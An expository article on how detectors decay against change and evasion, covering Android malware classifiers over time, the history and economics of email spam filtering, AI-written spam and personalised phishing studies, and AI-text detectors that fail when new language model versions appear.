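A classifier's owner also needs to know how quickly it gets worse. Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a measure called Area Under Time (AUT), which is the area under a graph of the classifier's monthly scores, scaled so that a perfect record gives 1. If the scores in N successive months are s₁ to s_N, then:

AUT = [(s₁ + s₂)/2 + (s₂ + s₃)/2 + … + (s_{N−1} + s_N)/2] / (N − 1)

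Suppose a classifier's F1 is 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 in four successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45, and the mean of those three is the AUT, 0.58. A rival that scores 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.60 has an AUT of 0.63. The rival is the better choice for anyone who can't update the classifier, although its F1 is much lower in the first month.

In the real test, which covered 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a neural network using Drebin's features 0.64. Drebin beat the network for the first few months and then fell behind, although the two had performed about equally well on shuffled data.

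AUT has drawbacks too. It depends on the length of the test, and a classifier that works well for a year and then collapses can get the same score as one that is mediocre throughout. When the monthly score is F1, AUT also varies with the proportion of malware in the test data.

### Twelve years of apps

Two newer collections extend the record to 2025. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,008,381 apps, and *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) contains 858,859. The two teams share several members and both used AndroZoo, so their results are not independent. Both collections omit 2015 because AndroZoo has too few usable entries for that year.

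The table shows results for LightGBM, a widely used type of classifier that combines many decision trees. It used static features, which can be read from an app's files without running the app. The McNdroid version was trained on apps from 2013, and the LAMDA version on apps from 2013 and 2014.

| Apps tested | McNdroid: F1 | McNdroid: ROC area | LAMDA: F1 | LAMDA: misses | LAMDA: false positive rate |
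|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close in time to the training apps | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 64% | 1.3% |

In McNdroid, F1 fell by more than half, while the area under the ROC curve fell much less, to 0.84. This means the old classifier still ranked the malicious app above the harmless one in 84% of pairs. Its ranking was still informative, but its threshold was no longer in the right place. In LAMDA, misses rose from 2% to 64% while false positives became rarer, which suggests that newer malware received lower scores and fell below the unchanged threshold.

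Making such a classifier flag apps more readily can recover some of the loss. Pendlebury and colleagues did this by raising the share of malware in the training data, without labelling any new apps. When they raised it from 10% to 25%, Drebin's misses over two years fell from 3,851 to 2,815, but its false positives rose from 965 to 2,156. MaMaDroid's AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53 when half of its training apps were malware.

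However, a new threshold would not restore the original performance, because the ranking had also got worse. The share of pairs in the wrong order had risen from about 2% to 16%. The owner would also need some recent apps with reliable labels to choose the new threshold.

Part of the fall in F1 happens because malware became rarer in the dataset, not because the detectors decayed. Malware made up 40% of the McNdroid apps from 2013 but only a little over 1% of those from 2024 and 2025. A detector that always catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps would have an F1 of 0.91 at the 2013 share and about 0.32 at the 2024 and 2025 share, while its ROC area would stay the same. The change in malware's share cannot explain the drop in 2016 and 2017, when malware was still more than a third of the collection.

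The averages also hide very large differences between years. In McNdroid, the average F1 of 0.40 for 2016–2017 had a standard deviation of 0.32, and the average of 0.36 for later years had a standard deviation of 0.24. The earlier period contains only two years, so the classifier probably scored around 0.7 in one and 0.1 in the other. Haque and colleagues found a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017, a partial recovery from 2019 to 2022 and another drop between 2023 and 2024. The last drop is based on few malicious apps, since LAMDA has 794 from 2024 and just 23 from 2025. On an older collection that ends in 2018, the same type of classifier's score fell from 0.86 to 0.67 and then stayed there. Time since training therefore predicts poorly how badly a classifier will perform.

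Kamol and colleagues also tried giving the classifier more evidence, including records of what each app did in a sandbox and a map of how its functions call one another. The best combination raised F1 for 2018–2025 from 0.36 to 0.48, but the ROC area fell from 0.84 to 0.79, so the extra evidence did not improve the classifier's overall ranking of malicious apps above benign ones.

### What it costs to slow the decay

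The simplest remedy is to label every new app and retrain the classifier each month. Active learning reduces the work by having analysts label only a few apps, usually those the classifier is least sure about. The classifier can also abstain, setting doubtful apps aside for a person to inspect. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the three remedies over their two test years.

| Remedy | Apps to label or inspect | Drebin: AUT | MaMaDroid: AUT |
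|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Label the least certain 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Label the least certain 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Label the least certain 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Abstain when unsure | 10,283 (Drebin), 3,595 (MaMaDroid) | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The first labels helped by far the most. For Drebin, 709 labels gave more than half of the improvement that came from labelling everything, and 3,589 gave about 85%. Even with everything labelled, both classifiers scored lower than they had on shuffled data, presumably in part because new malware kept arriving between updates.

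Abstention was less reliable. Drebin had to set aside 10,283 apps to reach about the same AUT that it had reached with 709 labels, and MaMaDroid did worse with abstention than with no remedy. One likely reason is that a classifier's confidence scores become outdated along with its classifications, so it doesn't abstain on malware it confidently classifies as harmless.

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, found a similar pattern with a different classifier and newer apps, from 2021 to 2023. Without updates, the classifier's AUT was 0.61. Fifty new labels a month raised this to 0.72, and 400 a month raised it to 0.77. Abstaining on 400 apps a month, with no new labels, gave 0.75. On apps from 2014 to 2018, 50 labels a month gave an AUT of 0.71, while 400 abstentions a month gave only 0.63. This makes sense because a label also helps the classifier with later apps, while an abstention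 avoids at most one mistake. Combining 400 labels with 400 abstentions a month raised the AUT on the newer apps to 0.86.

The choice of apps to label matters as well. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) found that a classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months of training. Over seven years of data, a classifier without updates missed 38% of malware on average. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method reduced this to 14%, while their own method reduced it to 9%, with a false positive rate of 0.48%. Their method selects apps for labelling that fit poorly with the labelled examples they most resemble. In one case, it sent analysts samples from the malware family causing the most misses, which the earlier method had overlooked. They estimated that it needed an eighth as many labels for the same performance.

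Even this method did poorly on the longer record. Kamol and colleagues applied it to McNdroid with static features. For 2018–2025, its F1 was 0.62 with 50 labels a month, 0.67 with 100, 0.70 with 200 and 0.71 with 400. The low base rate of malware in the last years lowers these scores, but each doubling of the labels evidently helped less than the one before. Another method, CADE, reached only 0.21 with 400 labels a month.

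A company can manage labelling budgets of this size. McFadden and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that an average company could review 80 apps a day, or about 2,400 a month. They also cite an upper estimate of 10,000 apps submitted to Google's store each day. Labelling even 1% of those would take 100 reviews a day, which may be more than such a company can do.

Some researchers therefore let the classifier label apps itself. This is risky because its mistakes become training data for the next version. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier system that relied entirely on its own labels and quickly "poisoned" itself in this way. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) combines expert labels with the classifier's own. Experts first label a few informative apps, and the classifier retrains on them and then labels the apps it is confident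 about. On both Android and Windows malware, this cut the number of expert labels by up to 90%, with performance comparable to labelling everything. *CITADEL* (2025) takes a similar approach because the scale of Android malware makes sustained labelling impractical. The weak point is malware that the classifier confidently labels as harmless, since experts may never see it and it would then enter the training data as a harmless app.

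### Doubtful labels and changing apps

All these results depend on labels from other detectors. Researchers usually count an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines on VirusTotal flag it, and as harmless if none does. If every engine misses a malicious app, it is labelled harmless, and a classifier that catches it is scored as making a false positive. Researchers discard apps with one to three flags, which were about 13% of AndroZoo when Pendlebury and colleagues used it. This removes many of the hardest cases and probably makes the classifiers look better than they are.

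The engines' verdicts also change over time. Haque and colleagues compared old and new verdicts on the malware in LAMDA. Among samples from 2017, about 5% no longer counted as malware and 48% had fewer flags than before. In most other years, under 1% no longer counted as malware. Poor labels may therefore explain part of the sharp drop in 2017. They are unlikely to explain most of the decay, because the researchers repeated their test separately on malware with each flag count from four to 13, and F1 fell steeply every time.

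Slow labels are a bigger problem for the remedies. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their collection in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. They simulated retraining a classifier each month on verdicts that had already settled, which a real company could not do unless its own analysts labelled the apps. Retraining may therefore recover less accuracy in practice.

Evasion does not account for all the decay, because harmless apps also change as developers adopt new tools and Android adds and removes functions. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those from 2013 and found that the features of harmless apps had changed more than those of malware, especially the way their functions call one another. Haque and colleagues found that false positives remained rare, and suggested that harmless apps had stayed fairly consistent. These findings are compatible,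 because an app can change a great deal without coming to resemble malware.

The mix of malware changes too. In McNdroid, a family called dnotua grew from 35 apps in 2016 to 3,547 in 2017, which was 18% of that year's malware. Over the same period dowgin, the largest family in 2014, shrank from 2,259 apps to 32. A classifier trained on 2013 data, which contained two examples of dnotua, could fail on the new mix even if no malware author had tried to evade detection. The collections don't record why a family appeared or disappeared, so we can't tell from them how much of the decay was due to deliberate evasion.

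The speed of decay may also be specific to Android. In an extended version of the *TESSERACT* study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) found less drift in Windows malware and malicious PDFs.

These tests also don't include attackers who adapt to the classifier. Malware authors probably had no reason to evade Drebin or a LightGBM model in a university laboratory, although they had good reason to evade commercial antivirus products. Pendlebury and colleagues treat deliberate attacks on a classifier as a worst case of drift and leave them out of their experiments. An attacker who could test malware against one of these classifiers might make it fail much sooner, and the monthly label budgets don't show how much effort that would take.

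## Email spam filters

A large email provider gets new labels every minute because recipients read their mail and report the spam, whereas Android malware researchers wait about a year for reliable labels. This is one reason people cite spam filters as detectors that kept working against opponents who adapt. The example is strong for bulk advertising but much weaker for targeted fraud.

### Filtering by words

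The filters that became popular in the early 2000s applied Bayes' rule to the words in an email. The owner trains such a filter on mail that people have already sorted. Suppose the training set has 1,000 spam emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, with these counts for three words:

| Word | Spam emails containing it | Legitimate emails containing it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 200 | 5 | 40 |
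| cheap | 150 | 30 | 5 |
| meeting | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |

If half of all incoming mail is spam, the odds that a new email is spam start at 1. The filter multiplies these odds by the ratio for each word it finds. For an email with "cheap" and "pills", the odds become 1 × 5 × 40 = 200, which is a probability of 200/201, or 99.5%. With a threshold of 99%, the filter flags the email. The multiplication assumes that words occur independently, but "cheap" and "pills" often appear together, so the calculated probability is too high. The filter may still rank emails well.

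Spammers responded by adding harmless words and misspelling the ones that filters associate with spam. If the same email also contains "meeting", the odds fall to 20 and the probability to 95%, below the threshold. If the spammer misspells "pills", the filter has no count for the new spelling and the odds fall to 5. Retraining undoes both tricks. Once 100 of the 1,000 spam emails contain "meeting", the word's ratio is 1 and adding it no longer helps the spammer. The misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence than the original word, because legitimate mail almost never contains it.

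Each trick worked only briefly but took little effort, so spammers automated the process. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes how spammers responded to content filters by writing software that makes every message different, much as malware authors had done with polymorphism. Spammers also sent more email, and by 2008 they were sending an estimated total of more than 120 billion messages a day.

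### What large providers added

*The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) described how Google filtered email using hand-written rules, rules learned from examples, grouping of similar messages and a reputation score for each sender. Many of these methods overlapped, so one could catch an email that another missed.

A sender's reputation is only useful if spammers can't impersonate that sender, and the original email protocols let anyone write any address in the sender field. Two authentication systems address this. Under Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server signs each email cryptographically, and the receiver checks the signature using a key that the domain's owner publishes. As with signed software,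 passing either check shows where an email came from but not whether the recipient wants it.

Google then scored each domain and network address by how much spam and legitimate mail came from it, based on its own filter's decisions and users' clicks on "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". If a sender's score was very low, Google labelled its mail as spam immediately. Rewording an email doesn't improve this score, so the spammer needs a new sender, and new senders don't last long. Kanich and colleagues watched 40,864 hijacked computers that were sending spam, and 81% of them appeared on a single public blocklist. Most of those were listed before they received the instructions the researchers observed, and the rest were typically added within about an hour and a half.

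User reports have weaknesses too. Taylor and colleagues noted that many people rarely or never report spam. If most recipients of a new kind of spam ignore it, the unreported copies may enter the training data as legitimate mail. False positives are even harder to learn from, because few people check their spam folders. Users also disagree about bulk mail such as newsletters, which some of them want. Even so, most people can recognise an advertisement for pills. Detectors of AI-written text have no comparable source of labels, because readers often can't tell whether a model wrote an essay.

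Speed matters as much as the number of labels. Taylor and colleagues report that the source and content of spam can change hourly during a concerted campaign. According to Google's *So much time, so little spam*, a new type of junk mail is often blocked within minutes of first appearing. Google also decided not to sort the spam folder by score, although this would have helped users find false positives, because it would have given information to spammers, who regularly tested whether their own messages arrived.

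As authentication spread, spammers began to send from accounts at reputable email services, including Gmail. According to slides by Google (2012), after Gmail opened to the public, teams of people solved the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups for $1 per thousand, and within months more than half of all outgoing Gmail was spam. Google added risk scoring, phone verification for suspicious accounts and operations against account sellers. By 2012 it reported no major outgoing spam campaigns from accounts that spammers had created. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google touts Gmail security*, many spammers had turned to stealing real people's accounts, which takes more work than creating new ones.

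Spammers also continued to evade text classifiers with lookalike letters, invisible characters and irrelevant keywords. In 2023 Google announced that it had replaced the part of Gmail's spam classifier that converts text into numbers. The new component, RETVec, represents each word using its characters and was trained partly on altered text, so a misspelled word gets numbers similar to those of the original. Google reported that the change improved spam detection by 38%, lowered the false positive rate by 19.4% and cut the model's use of specialised processors by 83%.

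These changes are relative to a baseline that the announcement doesn't give. A true positive rate can rise by 38% only if it starts at about 72% or lower, and Google had long put the rate for Gmail's whole system above 99%, so the figure can't describe the whole system. It probably describes the text classifier alone, or a harder subset of mail. Still, the detector itself improved, because a different threshold alone wouldn't reduce both misses and false positives. There was room for a large improvement even after two decades of filtering.

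### Where the figure of 99.9% comes from

Gmail is often said to block 99.9% of spam, and every version of the claim goes back to Google. Google (2013) stated that Gmail filtered out "well over 99% of incoming spam", which is a true positive rate. Somanchi (2015) wrote on the Gmail blog that less than 0.1% of the email in the average inbox was spam, which is a different measure. Four days later, *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* (Van Allen, 2015) reported this as the share of spam blocked.

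The two measures are equal only when spam and legitimate mail arrive in equal amounts. If an inbox has 999 legitimate emails and one spam email, and 999 other spam emails went to the spam folder, the filter caught 99.9% of the spam. If the same inbox came from mail that was one tenth spam, about 111 spam emails arrived and the filter caught 99.1% of them. If the mail was nine tenths spam, the filter caught 99.99%.

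Google later adopted the stronger wording. CircleID (2019) quotes the company as saying it blocks over 99.9% of spam, malware and phishing (emails that trick people into revealing passwords or other private information). Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* makes the same claim without explaining how the company counts the spam it misses. Researchers have since repeated the figure. For example, the 2025 paper *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* presents it as a detection rate, with one spam message in a thousand getting through.

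According to its older explainer, Google measured spam in inboxes by user reports. If it still does, the figure leaves out spam that nobody reports, including fraud that the victim never recognises.

An outside measurement suggests the claim is plausible for bulk spam. In 2008, Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to the mailing lists of a large spam operation. About one in 14,600 of its pharmacy advertisements reached a Gmail inbox, one in 58,000 reached a Yahoo inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox. That puts Gmail's true positive rate above 99.99%. A commercial filter at the researchers' university, set slightly looser than the default, let through one in 760. But this was a single huge campaign, the easiest kind to recognise, and the researchers warned against using the results to rank the services.

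Even a miss rate of 0.1% lets through a lot of spam in total. Dark Reading's *Google Blocks 231B Spam, Phishing Emails in Past 2 Weeks* reports that Gmail stopped about 15 billion unwanted emails a day in 2022. If that was 99.9% of the total, about 15 million a day got through, or one per user every 100 days, based on the 1.5 billion users Gmail had in 2019. Somanchi put the share of wanted mail that landed in the spam folder at under 0.05%, so someone who receives 20 wanted emails a day would lose at most about one in 100 days. When half of incoming mail is spam, a filter with those error rates has a precision above 99.9%, but its precision would be lower if spam were rarer.

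### What a spam campaign earns

A spammer doesn't need to beat the filter often, only often enough to make money. A campaign pays if

conversion rate × profit per sale > cost of sending one email

where the conversion rate is the share of emails sent that lead to a sale. Kanich and colleagues measured it by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and replacing the links in some of its spam with links to harmless copies of the advertised websites. One campaign sold pharmaceuticals. The other two, disguised as a greeting card and an April Fool's joke, tried to infect more computers.

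| Stage | Pharmacy | Greeting card | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 348 million | 84 million | 40 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 83 million | 21 million | 10 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Purchases or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The pharmacy campaign made one sale per 12.5 million emails. Its 28 orders averaged close to $100 and totalled about $2,700. Spammers usually advertised for someone else's shop and earned a commission of 40 to 50%. At 50%, they would have earned about $1,400 from this campaign, or $4 per million emails.

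Renting a network to send spam cost a little under $80 per million emails, so the campaign would have cost nearly $28,000, about 20 times what it earned. Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that its operators were advertising for themselves and paying only to maintain the network. If so, an extra cost of 0.0004 cents per email would have wiped out the income.

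Filters reduce the number of sales a spammer makes per email sent. If a filter's true positive rate rises from 99% to 99.5%, half as much spam reaches inboxes, and the spammer must send twice as many emails to make the same number of sales. At 99.9%, the spammer must send ten times as many as at 99%. An improvement of less than one percentage point can therefore end a campaign whose profit margin is already thin.

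The earnings estimate is rough. It rests on 28 attempted purchases, all of which failed because the researchers' website showed an error message when a visitor tried to pay. CCIED's *Spamalytics* project page cautions that other campaigns may have quite different conversion rates. The researchers also saw only about 1.5% of Storm's network. Despite the tiny return on each email, the same rate of sales across the whole network would have brought in about $3.5 million a year before commissions and costs.

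Spammers have to pay for more than delivery. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the rest of the business. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam over three months, followed them to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders to see who handled the money. Just three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

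Banks were also the hardest part to replace. A new domain name could cost under $1, and web hosting was cheap and plentiful. A new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks of paperwork, and the researchers found no provider that could open one in under five days. When they placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers were still using the same banks. Most of those that had switched used banks already on the researchers' list, and three had moved to the only new bank that appeared.

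Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers, as they already refused some online gambling payments. Investigators could identify a new bank with a few test purchases, faster than a seller could find another. With filtering, the evader usually has the advantage, because they can change an email in seconds and the defender has to catch up. The study compared how concentrated the sellers' suppliers were and how hard each would be to replace. It didn't test filtering or pressure on payments, though it is often cited as evidence that pressure on payments works better.

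### AI-written spam and phishing

Language models make it easy to write a different, fluent email for every recipient. The best evidence on how widely spammers use them comes from the security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who examined unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by the end of that period models were writing 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise attacks, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

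These shares come from detectors, which make errors. The researchers assumed that people wrote nearly all email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used that email to measure the false positive rate. If a detector with an assumed false positive rate of 2% flags 14% of emails, the true AI share is about 12% if it catches all AI-written emails, and about 15% if it catches 80% of them. If it flags 51%, the corresponding shares are about 50% and 63%. These estimates would be too high if people have since begun to write more like language models, because the false positive rate would now be higher than the one measured on the older email.

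Other figures are less well defined. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, cites an industry report in which 82.6% of phishing emails showed "signs of AI use". That phrase could cover anything from a corrected typing error to an entirely machine-written message. The survey also cites $10.3 million in reported losses from phishing involving language models in 2025.

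So far, spammers seem to have used the models more to improve their writing than to change their methods. Barracuda found that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes than the others, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently to test which wording got past filters and attracted the most clicks. The study's lead author, quoted by Columbia Engineering, said better writing makes spam harder to detect. That is likely for filters that rely on wording, but the study counted AI-written emails only among those already identified as spam or fraud, so it can't show how many went undetected.

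Tests of filters on AI-written email give mixed results. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) reports that filters built on fixed rules and features do much worse once a language model has rephrased the email. The paper also tests two language models as filters on 3,300 real emails and 19,800 synthetic variants. They detected phishing well without special training but had trouble separating spam from legitimate mail, which depends partly on what the recipient wants. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier detector trained only on ordinary phishing and harmless emails. It reached an F1 of 91% on a test with 333 AI-written phishing emails aimed at particular people, so AI-written phishing can still resemble the older kind closely enough for a detector to recognise it.

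These tests mainly concern an email's content. Gmail's filter also uses the sender's history, authentication and the reputation of any links, none of which a spammer can improve by rewriting the text. Writing was never a large part of the cost of bulk spam, and there has been no obvious rise in the volume of blocked mail since AI made writing cheaper. *Understanding differences between corporate and consumer Gmail threats* (Zand and Eranti, 2017) reported that Gmail blocked over 10 million emails a minute, and Google's current page gives a figure of nearly 10 million. Both numbers are round, and Google may count differently now.

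### Targeted fraud

The effort of writing matters much more when an email is meant for one person. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent harmless phishing emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Language models found public information about some of the employees and wrote each of them a personal message.

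| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Standard, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Standard, written by a model | 3.7% |
| Personal, written by a model | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by a security researcher | 24.2% |

The model's personalised emails cost about 3 cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. An attacker with a single valuable target would still do better with a human writer, while one with thousands of targets would choose the model. The experiment doesn't show how many such emails a filter would stop, because the university had set its spam filter to let them through. The employees also knew that a training exercise was coming, so unprepared people might click more often.

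At 3 cents each, a million personal emails would cost $30,000, far more than the $4 that a pharmacy campaign earns per million. But a single successful fraud can bring in thousands of dollars. If 10% of recipients click and one click in 1,000 leads to a fraudulent transfer of $10,000, each email that reaches an inbox is worth $1 on average. A filter that stopped 90% of the emails would reduce this to 10 cents per email sent, still more than three times the cost of writing it. Ignoring other expenses such as accounts and domains, the filter would have to stop 97% for the attacker to only break even. If the average theft were $100,000, it would have to stop 99.7%.

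Such a filter would also have to work with a much lower base rate. Czybik and colleagues cite a Barracuda study in which emails tailored to their recipients made up only 0.1% of phishing but were linked to 66% of data breaches. If one email in 100,000 is targeted fraud, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.05% would flag about 50 legitimate emails for every fraudulent one. Blocking all of them would annoy many people, but delaying them briefly might not. Google already delays under 0.05% of messages, on average, to check them more thoroughly for phishing. A first filter with a precision of about 2% would be good enough for choosing which emails to delay, if it caught nearly all of the fraud.

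## Detectors of AI-written text when new models appear

Spammers rewrite their emails to get past filters, but a student who hands in an essay straight from a chatbot has done nothing to fool a detector. If a detector that used to catch such essays starts to miss them, the cause is drift, which happens because AI companies keep releasing models that write differently from earlier ones and because people's writing changes too.

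### How the detectors work

One of the two main designs for AI-text detectors is a trained classifier, like those for Android apps. Its developers usually start with human texts from before 2022, when few people used language models, and have a model rewrite each one. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) call these rewrites "synthetic mirrors" in *Hitting a Moving Target*. Both texts in a pair cover the same subject, so the classifier has to learn differences in style. The labels are reliable, and a developer can easily produce thousands of them on the day a new model comes out.

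The other design uses a language model's own word probabilities and needs no examples of AI text. A language model can give each successive word in a text a probability. If a phrase's four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their geometric mean is about 0.35, and the inverse of that, 2.8, is the phrase's perplexity. A phrase whose words have probabilities of 1/4, 1/16, 1/2 and 1/32 has a perplexity of 8. Language models mostly produce words they rate as probable, so the simplest detectors of this kind flag text with low perplexity.

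Plain or formulaic human writing also has low perplexity, so newer tests add a comparison. Binoculars, for example, compares a text's perplexity with a second figure, roughly how improbable one model's predicted words are according to another model. In practice, such tests have not coped with new models better than trained classifiers have, although they should, because they do not depend on any particular AI writer.

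### From a withdrawn classifier to near-perfect scores

Early detectors were poor. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the company's trained classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If one essay in ten were AI-written, only about 24% of the essays it flagged would be AI-written. OpenAI released the classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it in July because of its low accuracy. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* mentions a widely cited 2023 test of 14 tools that found them "neither accurate nor reliable".

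Two years later the best commercial products were far better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. They had four language models write a counterpart to each passage, then ran three commercial detectors and an old public one on all the human and AI text. The table gives the results with each detector's threshold set to 0.5 on its own scale. The ranges cover the four models.

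| Detector | False positive rate | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| RoBERTa, trained on text from GPT-2 | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

With zero false positives among 1,992 passages, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. OriginalityAI's 37% miss rate was for Claude Opus 4, and much of it came from a badly placed threshold, as with the old Android classifiers. Its area under the ROC curve was above 0.98 for every model and type of text, and with thresholds tuned to each type it missed under 5%. The classifier in the last row was trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and has not been updated. It now flags nearly everything.

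All four language models were on the market before the test, so developers could have trained the detectors on the models' output. Jabarian and Imas did not expect their results to last, and recommended regular public audits like the stress tests that regulators give banks.

### Twenty-three model versions

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how long such results last. They had 23 model versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. Fourteen versions came from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba, all released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version reduced the abstract to a list of key points, then expanded the list into a new abstract.

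The researchers trained classifiers on about 3,200 of the papers and tested them on about 800 others. They converted curved quotation marks, special dashes and similar typography to plain characters in all the texts, so the classifiers could not use them as a shortcut. They set each threshold so the classifier flagged 1% of human abstracts it had never seen. The table shows how many rewrites the classifiers caught, depending on which versions supplied the training texts.

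| Training texts | Rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| The version under test | Median 99.9% |
| That version and the same company's earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
| The company's earlier versions only | At least 85.5% for 18 of 20 versions, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| The company's first version in the study only | 0.6% or less for GPT-5 and every later OpenAI version, but 86% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 |

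The third row matters most in practice, because text from a new model reaches a journal before anyone has trained a detector on it. Detectors usually still work on text from a new model, but when they fail, they fail almost completely and without warning. A classifier trained on Meta's first two versions caught 99.2% of rewrites by the third, Llama 4 Maverick, but one trained on all three caught only 3.8% of rewrites by the next version, Muse-Glimmer. The Android classifiers also decayed unevenly, partly because the mix of malware families changed, whereas here a single product release was enough to cause the failure.

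Detectors also missed many rewrites under other set-ups. When Nakajima and Mizuno loosened the threshold to allow 5% false positives, detection rose only to 57.9% for GPT-5 and 14.0% for Muse-Glimmer. A much simpler detector, based only on which words occur in each sentence, did worse on both. Classifiers trained on any of OpenAI's three newest versions also missed text from an older model, catching at most 0.2% of rewrites by GPT-4. A journal that trains its detector only on the latest model will therefore miss authors who still use an old one.

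Ready-made public detectors did much worse than the trained classifiers. At the same 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught a median of 2.5% of rewrites across the 23 versions. Fast-DetectGPT, another test based on word probabilities, caught 4.3%. The best result for any public detector on any version was 30.3%.

The near-perfect scores in the first row apply to abstracts that a model has completely rewritten. In a smaller trial with 500 abstracts, Nakajima and Mizuno also prompted models only to improve clarity and coherence. Classifiers trained on the model version being tested caught a median of 75.9% of these abstracts, compared with 97.3% for full rewriting at the same scale. The main results cover abstracts from one journal and models from three companies. The study excluded Anthropic's Claude models because of the company's terms, and it did not include Google's models.

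### Measuring how far apart two models are

Nakajima and Mizuno looked for a property of the text that would explain which detectors carry over to which models. They counted how often each word appears in each version's rewrites. If P and Q are the word frequencies of two versions and M is the average of the two, the distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × D(P‖M) + ½ × D(Q‖M)

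where D(P‖M) is the sum, over all words, of P(word) × log₂[P(word)/M(word)]. The distance is 0 if the two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. For example, imagine two versions that use only the words "shows" and "reveals". If the first uses "shows" 75% of the time and the second uses it 25% of the time, M is 50% for each word and the distance is 0.19.

A detector trained on one version did worse on another the greater the distance between the two. Over all 253 pairs of versions, the rank correlation between distance and detection was −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. It was still −0.80 after the researchers adjusted for the time between releases, the companies involved and the length of the texts. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions farthest from their closest predecessor at the same company. Versions from different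 companies were often similar, so a classifier trained on a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 99.5% of rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, a model of about the same age.

Nakajima and Mizuno suggest using the distance as an early warning, since it requires only a sample of the new model's writing. However, anyone with such a sample can test the detector more directly by running it on the sample and counting the misses. The distance is more useful for explaining those misses. It suggests that the classifiers largely learn the words each model tends to use, and that they fail when those words change.

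Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*. They trained classifiers on two standard collections of human and AI text, using 30 measurable features of writing, such as vocabulary and sentence structure. The classifiers scored well on the collection they were trained on and much worse on other text, and the features that mattered most differed greatly between the two collections.

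### One detector or many

An editor does not know which model version an author used, so a detector for one version is not enough. Nakajima and Mizuno compared two ways to cover all 23 versions. The first runs a specialised classifier for each version and flags an abstract if any of them does. The second trains a single classifier on rewrites from every version.

| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed | Median miss rate over all versions |
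|---|---|---|---|
| 23 classifiers, each with its own 1% threshold | 11.9% | 1.4% | Under 0.1% |
| 23 classifiers with a shared threshold | 1.1% | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| One classifier for all versions | 0.8% | 33.8% | 2.8% |

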